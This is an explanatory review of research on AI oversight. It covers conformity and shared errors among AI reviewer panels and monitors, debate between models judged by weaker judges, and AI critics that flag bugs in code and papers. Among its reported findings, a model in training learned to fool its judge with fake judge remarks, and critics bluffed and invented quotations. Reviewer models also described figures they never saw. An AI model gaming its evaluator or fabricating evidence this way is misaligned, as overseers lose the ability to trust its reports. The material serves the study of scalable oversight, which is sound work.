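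In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists instead judged individual points from human and AI reviews of papers in the *Nature* family of journals, so models could get credit for points that no person had raised. According to the project page at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), the scientists judged 82–86% of the AI reviewers' points to be correct, compared with 92% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst-rated. They also considered the AI reviewers' points more important, on average, than those of the best-rated human. Some of the concerns that Wei and colleagues' measure ignores are therefore probably useful.

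But the same study supports the finding about shared judgment. The AI reviewers overlapped with one another far more than human reviewers did. Three AI reviewers together commented on most of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had criticised, but made only about half of the specific criticisms those reviewers had made.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. If they are right, some of the models' departures from human scores are improvements, but this would not make a panel's members more independent.

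Adding an error to a paper tests reviewers against a standard that doesn't depend on their opinions. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), each of four models reviewed 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and then reviewed versions with one deliberate error in the methods or statistics. The best model detected 60.5% of these errors and the worst 17.0%. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the original articles, and another did so for all of them.

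This disagreement is compatible with the hivemind effect. If one model always scores papers two points lower than another, their scores never match, but they rank the papers identically. Both can still rank the same bad paper too high. A developer can correct for a model's harshness by adjusting its scores, but that won't reveal a flaw that every model missed.

### Shared errors, deference and persuasion

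Models may end up agreeing because they shared an error from the start, deferred to the others or learned from a better argument. Researchers can detect shared errors by measuring each model's errors before the models communicate. In the study by Wei and colleagues, the shared errors were already large in the separate reviews. To distinguish deference from persuasion, researchers need an experiment that controls what each model sees.

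Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, and each copy answered those again under three separate conditions. In one, it reconsidered its answer without seeing the others. In another, it saw only the other copies' answers, and in the last it also saw their reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases, each pairing one copy with one question.

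In 37% of cases, the copy changed its answer when it merely reconsidered, so a study that counts every change as conformity would greatly overstate it. The rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. In 29.3% of the cases where GPT-4o kept its answer after reconsidering, it switched to another copy's answer after seeing the answers without the reasoning, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. In a smaller share of these cases, it switched only after reading the reasoning.

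| What preceded the change | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | One wrong answer to another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing only the others' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Also reading their reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The last row shows slightly fewer corrections than new errors, whereas it should show many more if models mainly learned from better arguments. These cases may understate the value of argument, because the copy had kept its answer under the other two conditions and so was unusually hard to sway. But a broader comparison gave a similar result. Hao and colleagues compared copies that started out wrong and had at least one correct peer with copies that started out right, adjusting for how many peers shared each copy's first answer. When the copies saw only answers, 33% of those that started out wrong adopted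 the right answer, and 24% of those that started out right adopted a wrong one. With reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%. Reading the arguments made the copies more likely to change their answers, but it increased changes to wrong answers about as much as changes to right ones.

In another test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of a copy's four peers had the right answer. When none did, the copy was right 5.6% of the time. A lone correct dissenter raised that only to 14.0%, but two correct peers raised it to 61.2% and three to 89.2%.

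These reviewers were copies of the same model, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, even though following the majority is often sensible.

Discussion made the majority vote no more accurate than reconsidering alone did. The majority was right on 76.2% of all the questions at first, and on 77.35% both after the copies reconsidered alone and after they read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning made the majority right on 107 questions it would have got wrong and wrong on another 107 it would have got right, and it used 57% more tokens. Individual copies did become more accurate, but this doesn't necessarily change the vote. If three of five copies are right and the other two join them, average accuracy rises but the majority's answer stays the same.

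Smaller models may conform more. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested small models one at a time, having ten copies of each discuss hard mathematics and science questions for three rounds. In the worst case, the copies adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time, and conformity was high even when each copy saw only two others. Some teams also discarded correct answers. The share of questions that at least one copy got right was up to 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the team got right. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because one of ten copies will sometimes guess correctly on a four-option question.

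Bertalanič and Fortuna showed some teams text about unrelated problems instead of each other's reasoning, to check whether the arguments mattered or only the added length. They also had copies of the model correct their own work alone. This was at least as accurate as discussion and used at most a half to a third as many tokens. The teams all consisted of identical models with no assigned roles, so the results are weaker evidence about mixed panels like the one that reviewed conference papers.

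### Attempts to restore independence

Wei and colleagues tested six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed, and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores.

Hao and colleagues' results help explain why discouraging conformity is not enough. They made copies less likely to follow their peers, regardless of which answer was right. This prevented both harmful and helpful changes of answer, and accuracy did not detectably improve. Telling a reviewer to stand firm helps when it is right, but also stops it from accepting a correction when it is wrong.

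The evidence on whether variety helps is mixed. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) borrows a model from physics in which each particle tends to line up with its neighbours. If every member of a group leans slightly towards the same wrong answer and tends to follow the others, the group can get stuck on that answer. Mixing different kinds of members made this less likely in the paper's experiments, and could improve decisions. But those experiments reduced each model's view to one of two options, and variety helps only if the members lean in different directions. Wei and colleagues' panel drew on eight model families, and its members still shared many errors. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that debating models often converged on similar answers despite efforts to make them more diverse. Bertalanič and Fortuna even found that copies of the same model conformed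 more when their first answers were more varied.

A more practical drawback of pointing out missed weaknesses is that someone has to find them first. A developer that already has a good list of what its monitors overlook can check those points directly.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested reading the monitors' internal states instead of their written verdicts, using probes, which are small programs trained to pick out a particular kind of information. The share of false claims that two monitors both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts (0.28 against 0.25). The improvement is useful, but a developer can't treat two probes as independent checks.

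Wei and colleagues caution against letting a panel score papers from start to finish without a person involved, but conclude that AI reviews are useful for raising concerns. King and Worthington describe how AAAI, another AI conference, already uses them in roughly this way. In 2026, it added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

### Is it groupthink?

The models' errors in the conference panel were already correlated when they wrote their separate reviews, so much of what went wrong was not groupthink. Groupthink involves suppressing doubts, and a reviewer that never noticed a flaw has no doubts about it. The term fits best when a model gives up a correct answer after learning only that others disagree, as GPT-4o did in 295 of Hao and colleagues' cases. It should not cover a model that changes its mind because of a sound argument.

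Even then, the reason probably differs from that of a director who stays silent to protect her seat. The model's behaviour looks more like the way Enron's directors and auditors relied on each other. Hao and colleagues use a distinction that the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew in 1955 between *normative influence*, in which people go along with a group to be accepted, and *informational influence*, in which they treat its opinion as evidence.

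Training may nevertheless produce something like a fear of disagreeing. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that this teaches models to prefer agreement to confrontation. A model trained this way might give in to its peers as a timid director would, even though it has nothing to lose by dissenting. Hao and colleagues' experiment can't be used to distinguish this habit from reasonably treating the number of peers who agree as evidence, because seeing the others' answers could trigger either.

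Asking models for private answers can help show whether they have suppressed their views or abandoned them. Baltaji and colleagues (2024), whose method Hao and colleagues describe, compared what models said during a discussion with their private answers before and after it. A model that changes only its public answer has suppressed its view, as a prudent director does. If its private answer changes too, it has abandoned the view, though Hao and colleagues' control shows that it might have done so without any discussion.

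A board would struggle to run this test because a director who is afraid to object in a meeting may not trust a promise of confidentiality. A developer can run it easily, and can also record each monitor's verdict before it sees the others' verdicts. If a monitor reports misconduct and then withdraws the report during the discussion, the developer can send the case to a person even if the final vote is unanimous.

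## Debate between two models before a weaker judge

When AI models discuss a question freely, they often converge on an answer whether or not it is right. In a *debate*, two models are instead rewarded for disagreeing. They argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. The judge is much like a board, which often can't check a manager's work but might be able to tell which of two experts has the better argument.

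### A game that a liar should lose

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the model learns by playing against itself, as programs have learned to play Go. After training, the developer can use the model's first answer without holding a debate.

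In one example, two models, Alice and Bob, advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the strongest objection to the other's case, so the judge can rely on a short exchange instead of a very long analysis that lists every argument for and against each place.

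Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with an example about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,600 primes below a million, when the true number is 78,498. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,600, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. Mathematicians believe that this class includes problems far too hard for such a judge to check alone.

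Only experiments can show whether the claim holds for real debates. In the first experiment, two agents disagreed about which handwritten digit an image showed, and revealed single pixels to a judge program that received no other information. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But agents cannot sway such a program with persuasive wording.

### A judge who cannot read the story

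*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate in ordinary language. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, and the judge had to answer a question about the story without seeing it. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Each debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

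In an invented example, two models debate why a captain in a story turned her ship back. One answers that she was running out of fuel, and quotes the line "The needle had sunk into the red." The other answers that she wanted to avoid the colony, and quotes "She had bent the needle herself that morning." Both quotations are genuine, but the second shows that she had tampered with the gauge, so the first is not evidence that she was low on fuel. A judge who can't read the story needs someone with a reason to look for the second line.

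Khan and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assigned the adviser the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate made up for much of what the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges more accurate under debate and less accurate with a single adviser. The debate result is encouraging, because training a model to win arguments will make it more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*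 (2024) describes debaters that were trained on questions of the same kind. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers, debate was the only method tested in which stronger arguers significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that, in earlier work, debates of only one or two turns did not significantly help judges with these questions.

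### When nothing is hidden

A judge who can't see the story gains from any honest quotation, so these results may partly show that debaters are good at finding evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less able. The study used nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and four AI judges of different strengths.

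Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but the paper acknowledges that this is an easy test because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also passed a harder test, beating a judge who answered alone, when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. On other tasks, the gain over the judge alone was small or absent.

Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, and the judge believed the adviser as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When a debater chose its answer and faced an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. An overseer who mainly fears approving bad work would probably accept that trade-off.

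In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The researchers scored judges on *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most answers are right.

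Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judge, compared with having the solver defend its own answer unopposed. For example, the score rose by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.6 debated before Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the score changed by 1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be chance, and the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony.

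Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but a developer can still measure both conditions before relying on debate. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. That finding is harder to reconcile with the original theory, in which Irving and colleagues expected the truth to emerge through a chain of objections and replies.

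Very weak judges may do better when the two models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. With the weakest judge, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average, but with two stronger judges it did worse than debate, by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from a single pair of advising models.

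### People and AI models as judges

People often come to a debate with an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI models. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a single AI adviser their accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. An adviser that agreed with a person's opinion often strengthened that opinion, whether or not it was right, and people often resisted an adviser that disagreed with them.

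In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a more specific question. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not improve with a single adviser.

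The effect of debate on accuracy varied among the AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is more promising with human judges, but their title refers to improvement, not accuracy. After debate, the five leading AI judges were right 79–96% of the time, far more often than the human judges. These AI judges probably knew much of the material already, so they had fewer errors for debate to correct.

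In further tests, Carro and colleagues told AI judges to hold true or false general beliefs. Debate significantly helped two of the five leading models. These tests are harder to interpret because a model that sticks to an assigned false belief may simply be following its instructions.

They also tested panels of judges, since some researchers hope that a jury would be harder to fool. When groups of people voted after a debate, with confident votes counting for more, they were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI judges, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Forcing three copies of one model to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

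### Judges swayed by style

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic: repeating early information, adding length, using jargon or slipping in logical fallacies. The researchers gave the tactic to the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others, without changing the facts of the story.

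On average, the tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The sample was too small to show an effect for any one tactic. Only 30% of readers correctly identified the manipulative side, and they chose it less often than the other readers did (48% against 63%).

Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average debater using these tactics would probably have less influence. But training also filters out arguments that don't work on the judge, so the selection is realistic for trained debaters.

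Readers were also right more often when the debater accusing the true culprit spoke first (63% against 41%). This evidence is weaker because there were only four stories, and the order of speakers was the same in every version of a story. The two stories in which the correct debater spoke first may just have been easier.

### Training against an opponent

Most of these experiments used debate only to help a judge decide, but debate was originally proposed as a way to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it that way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini model practised mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model, which was not trained during the experiment, judged its answers.

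When the model worked without an opponent, it learned to fool the judge. One trick was to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained such remarks. Its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic. The judge voted eight times on each answer. The solver's reward was the share of votes accepting the answer, and the critic's was the share rejecting it. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without an opponent and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate also kept accuracy close to its peak as training continued. This probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when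 to stop training.

The researchers also had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words, because in early trials without a limit its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate. In one version of its instructions, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely conceded, because conceding lost points. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed and invented quotations from the solver's work. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, so rebuttals may matter more in training than Elasky and colleagues found when they used debate only for judging.

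These results come from problems with definite answers. The researchers expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when a problem has no definite answer. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

### Flaws that neither side can find

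Bob wins the argument about prime numbers because he can tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates with people in every role and found that an honest debater often can't tell which part of an argument is wrong. A dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no solution to this *obfuscated arguments problem*. In the BlueDot Narrated recording of their post, they describe it as possibly an important limitation of debate.

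*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a huge number that is the product of two unknown primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A liar claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that this must be false for at least one range, but neither debater can tell which. If the honest debater has to pick one, it will probably pick a range that has no factor, and the liar will win.

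Their solution no longer requires the honest debater to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then pick one of the smaller claims and bet that the estimate for it is too high or too low, and it gains only if it is right about the direction. The two repeat the process with that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to check.

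Suppose the prover offers five claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each claim an 80% chance of being true. If a person can check the chosen claim straight away, a prover who bets that the estimate is too low gains 0.2 points when the claim is true and loses 0.8 when it is false. The total over all five claims is 4 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 0, so the prover can't profit from a flaw that neither side can find.

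Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can protect itself in this way without needing far more computing power than the prover, but only if each step contains few claims. Their bound on the estimator's work includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per step. That factor is 32,768 for five claims and over a billion for ten.

For an honest prover to win, it must be able to answer every smaller claim it puts forward, and its argument must be *stable*, meaning that slight doubts about the smaller claims cast only limited doubt on the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Most studies would still support the drug if a few of those findings turned out to be wrong. A long proof that collapses if any one step fails is much less stable, and an honest prover may lose with it even though every step is correct. The method rejects such arguments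 because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones. In code review, it would favour programmers who supply many overlapping tests, so that the result doesn't depend on any single doubtful test.

The original proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the researchers corrected in a July 2026 version. The theorem still assumes that the debaters have found their best strategies, which training may not achieve.

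### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A board that fears groupthink can ask a member to argue against management. Irving Janis recommended this, but research on such devil's advocates suggests they are a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes one experiment in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case, and learned that two others shared their preference for a low sum. In some groups a third person argued for a high sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and used the same words in both cases. The devil's advocate mostly led participants to think of more support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) examined the solutions that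 groups produced and again found the genuine dissenter more effective, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned view.

Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. She adds that a sincere dissenter can free others from the pressure of a unanimous majority even when the dissenter is wrong. Assigned opposition can still help. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* studied 25 groups, comparing devil's advocates with dialectical inquiry, in which people develop opposing plans. The groups with devil's advocates produced better assumptions but took longer to plan.

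A model assigned to defend one answer is also playing a role, so a judge has no reason to treat its objection as a sign that something is wrong. Elasky and colleagues' critic was free to agree, so its objections carried more information. Debaters also have an incentive that most devil's advocates lack, because in training they lose points unless they convince the judge. A director asked to object can do so politely, lose the vote and keep her seat.

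The closest equivalent on a board would be a rival executive with full access to the company's records and a bonus for every proposal she defeated. At Enron, she would have had good reason to obtain the report in which Andrew Fastow's fund claimed a 69% return. Debate therefore addresses the failures of directors who keep quiet to protect themselves and of directors who know too little to ask the right question. The rival would also attack good proposals, as the critic in the mathematics experiment did. She could do little about capture, because a board that wants to keep its chief executive can hear a strong case against him and still vote for him. A judge model reluctant to get another model shut down could do the same.

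### When both debaters are wrong

Debate can bring out only information that at least one debater has. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a copy of it acting as critic makes the same mistake on 120 of them. Even a perfect judge will hear a well-founded objection to only 80 of the wrong answers. Assigning the debaters opposite sides ensures that one of them defends the right answer to the other 120 questions, but that debater would have given the wrong answer itself and may have no good arguments to offer. The developer also can't use the disagreement to identify difficult cases, as it can with a split vote in a committee, because debaters assigned opposite sides disagree on every question.

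This is a practical concern because the debaters are often copies of one model, as they were in Carro and colleagues' work and in the training experiment with mathematics problems. A critic from another developer might know something that the solver does not, although models from different developers also share many errors. But adding an outside critic may not help unless it is also trained. In preliminary trials for the mathematics experiment, outside critics that did not learn during training gave results no better than having no critic. A developer who wants a critic with different blind spots may therefore have to train it alongside the solver as a separate model, which would take about twice as much memory.

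## AI critics that point out errors to a reviewer

In the debates that Elasky and colleagues studied, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. *Critique* uses only that statement. A critic model reads a piece of work and points out a specific error, and a reviewer, usually a person, checks whether the error is real. The critic doesn't decide whether to accept the work.

### Why a named error is easier to check

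Suppose a program should let users open only the files in a folder called `/safedir`. A coding agent writes this test:

```python
def allowed(path):
    return os.path.abspath(path).startswith("/safedir")
```

A reviewer is checking a function that should accept only files in the folder `/safedir`. The function works out a file's full path and checks whether it starts with `/safedir`, so it correctly accepts `/safedir/notes.txt` and rejects `/home/notes.txt`. An AI critic objects that it would also accept `/safedir_private/passwords.txt`, which is in a different folder. The reviewer tries that path, gets `True`, and knows within seconds that the objection is correct. Without the critic, the reviewer would have had to think of another folder whose name starts with `safedir`. This example is simplified from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024).

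The reviewer can dismiss some false objections just as quickly. A critic might claim that `/safedir/../passwords.txt` gets past the test, since the two dots mean "go up one folder". The reviewer tries it and gets `False`. Other objections take much longer to check. If a critic says that a medical trial chose the wrong comparison group, an expert might need a day to check, so the critique saves little work.

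### Learning to criticise

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early critic built at OpenAI. The model summarised some aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. People wrote criticisms of these summaries, and the model learned to write similar criticisms. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the kingdom was in a video game.

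The researchers then asked people to find flaws in summaries, with or without eight criticisms from the model. Some summaries contained a flaw that a human writer had deliberately made hard to spot. People found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. These writers judged 71% of the flaws reported with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those reported without it, so the critic raised the detection rate without noticeably raising the share of false objections. But even with help, people missed the planted flaw more than half the time, and most of the additional flaws they found across all the summaries were minor.

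### Flaws a model recognises but does not state

A model may be able to detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then picked the better one in two ways. One used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the other used its written criticisms, which people checked for validity and seriousness. If the estimates lead to better choices than the criticisms do, the model has detected something that it left out of its criticisms.

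With the summaries, the model could recognise poor work better than its written criticisms could expose it, and the gap did not shrink as models grew larger. The same was true of a logic puzzle, but for addition problems and reading comprehension, the written criticisms led to better choices than the model's own judgement did. Some of what the model recognised may not have been a flaw that anyone could name. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might have identified an author by writing style and guessed that this author's summaries were often poor.

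A developer can still use such an estimate to decide which work people should read most closely. But the reviewer has no particular error to check, and must either trust the estimate or search the whole piece.

### Planted bugs and invented ones

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT from GPT-4 to criticise code written by ChatGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model would score highly.

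The planted bugs gave the programmers a definite standard for judging critiques, so they would not prefer a critique just because it sounded expert. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

Programmers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time when the code contained planted bugs, and 63% of the time when it contained ChatGPT's own mistakes. The second test was easier for people because it used only mistakes that a person had already caught. CriticGPT also found more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

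However, CriticGPT's critiques contained invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people's did. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also a false one. The researchers could make critiques longer or shorter, but they did not know which balance between finding real bugs and avoiding false ones would be best for training.

People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs. These reviewers mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments, often deleting them and less often adding new ones.

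In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second person rated answers from the same supposedly flawless group without seeing a criticism, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The comparison probably overstates how much CriticGPT helped, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and people may accept objections too readily.

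### Critics in daily use

By December 2025, an AI reviewer was checking every proposed code change at OpenAI, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Unlike CriticGPT, it can read all the code that surrounds a change and run programs to test its suspicions. OpenAI chose to let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. The researchers want comments that make this quantity as large as possible:

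P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a reviewer takes 10 minutes to check a comment and loses another 20 if it is a false alarm. A comment with a 50% chance of being right about a bug that would later take four hours to fix saves, on average, 0.5 × 240 − 10 − 0.5 × 20, or 100 minutes. A comment with a 90% chance of being right about a typing error that would waste 5 minutes saves 0.9 × 5 − 10 − 0.1 × 20, or −7.5 minutes. A critic should therefore raise doubtful objections if the possible bug is serious, and leave out trivial ones even when they are certain to be right.

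Engineers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. An engineer can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. For changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer, the figure was 46%. Trębacz and colleagues consider this close enough to the 53% for human code to suggest that the reviewer isn't more lenient with code written by its own model. But the figure covers only the comments the reviewer made, so it leaves out bugs that both the agent and the reviewer miss.

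Anthropic reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its AI reviewers' findings as incorrect. In one case, the reviewers flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said they would not have caught the problem. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, adds that the reviewing agents must write a proof that each finding is valid. He estimates that the current system would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is a real improvement because those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time. However, the two figures come from different sets of changes, and engineers may not mark every wrong finding.

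*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that approves some code changes without a person. It combines an AI reviewer with fixed rules and a risk score, and sends riskier changes to people. Engineers later reversed the changes it handled a third as often as other changes, and the changes it handled caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Because the system picks safe changes, these figures don't measure how good the AI reviewer is.

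### Errors planted in scientific papers

A scientific paper is harder to check than a small code change, because an error in one passage may only become apparent from another many pages later. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models alter papers accepted at a machine-learning conference by inserting errors that undermined a central claim, and discarded the errors that were easy to find. Five models then read the 713 altered papers and listed up to ten suspicious passages in each, starting with the most serious.

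GPT-5 did best. Its list included the planted error in 39.1% of papers, but its first choice was right in only 9.0%. It listed about 8.5 passages per paper, so a person would have to read roughly 22 passages to find each planted error. Some of the other passages may have contained real flaws, and the study did not measure how many were false alarms. These models date from 2025, and the best model in Hamroun's 2026 test found 60.5% of a different set of planted errors.

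*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on conference submissions. The models found 12.1% of 145 planted errors when asked only for a review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check the numbers, tables and figures. Neither model detected any error that reversed the direction of a trend, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising.

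When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not seen, although the review form told them to write "not assessable" instead. An editor can catch these inventions by checking the figures in the paper, but not by reading the review alone. When Alharbi supplied the figures, the models gave higher scores and found fewer errors. Newer models may do better in all these respects. This study did not measure false alarms either.

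### Do reviewers check the critic or defer to it?

An AI critic's usefulness depends on the reviewer checking the errors it reports and still looking for ones it missed. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 developers, who reviewed short programs containing planted problems. They started with no existing review, a review by GPT-4, or a review that the researchers had written to cover every planted problem and presented as AI-generated.

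| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review covering every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per program (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines of code commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had then searched as thoroughly as those who worked alone, and GPT-4's misses had been independent of theirs, they would have found about 71%, but they found only 50%. They kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 had listed and mostly looked at the places it had pointed to. The additional problems they reported were mostly minor.

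The developers who had an AI review took about as long as those without one, so they did not simply copy its comments. Tufano and colleagues think they spent the time checking the comments. But they searched less thoroughly for errors themselves. The researchers suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have written their own.

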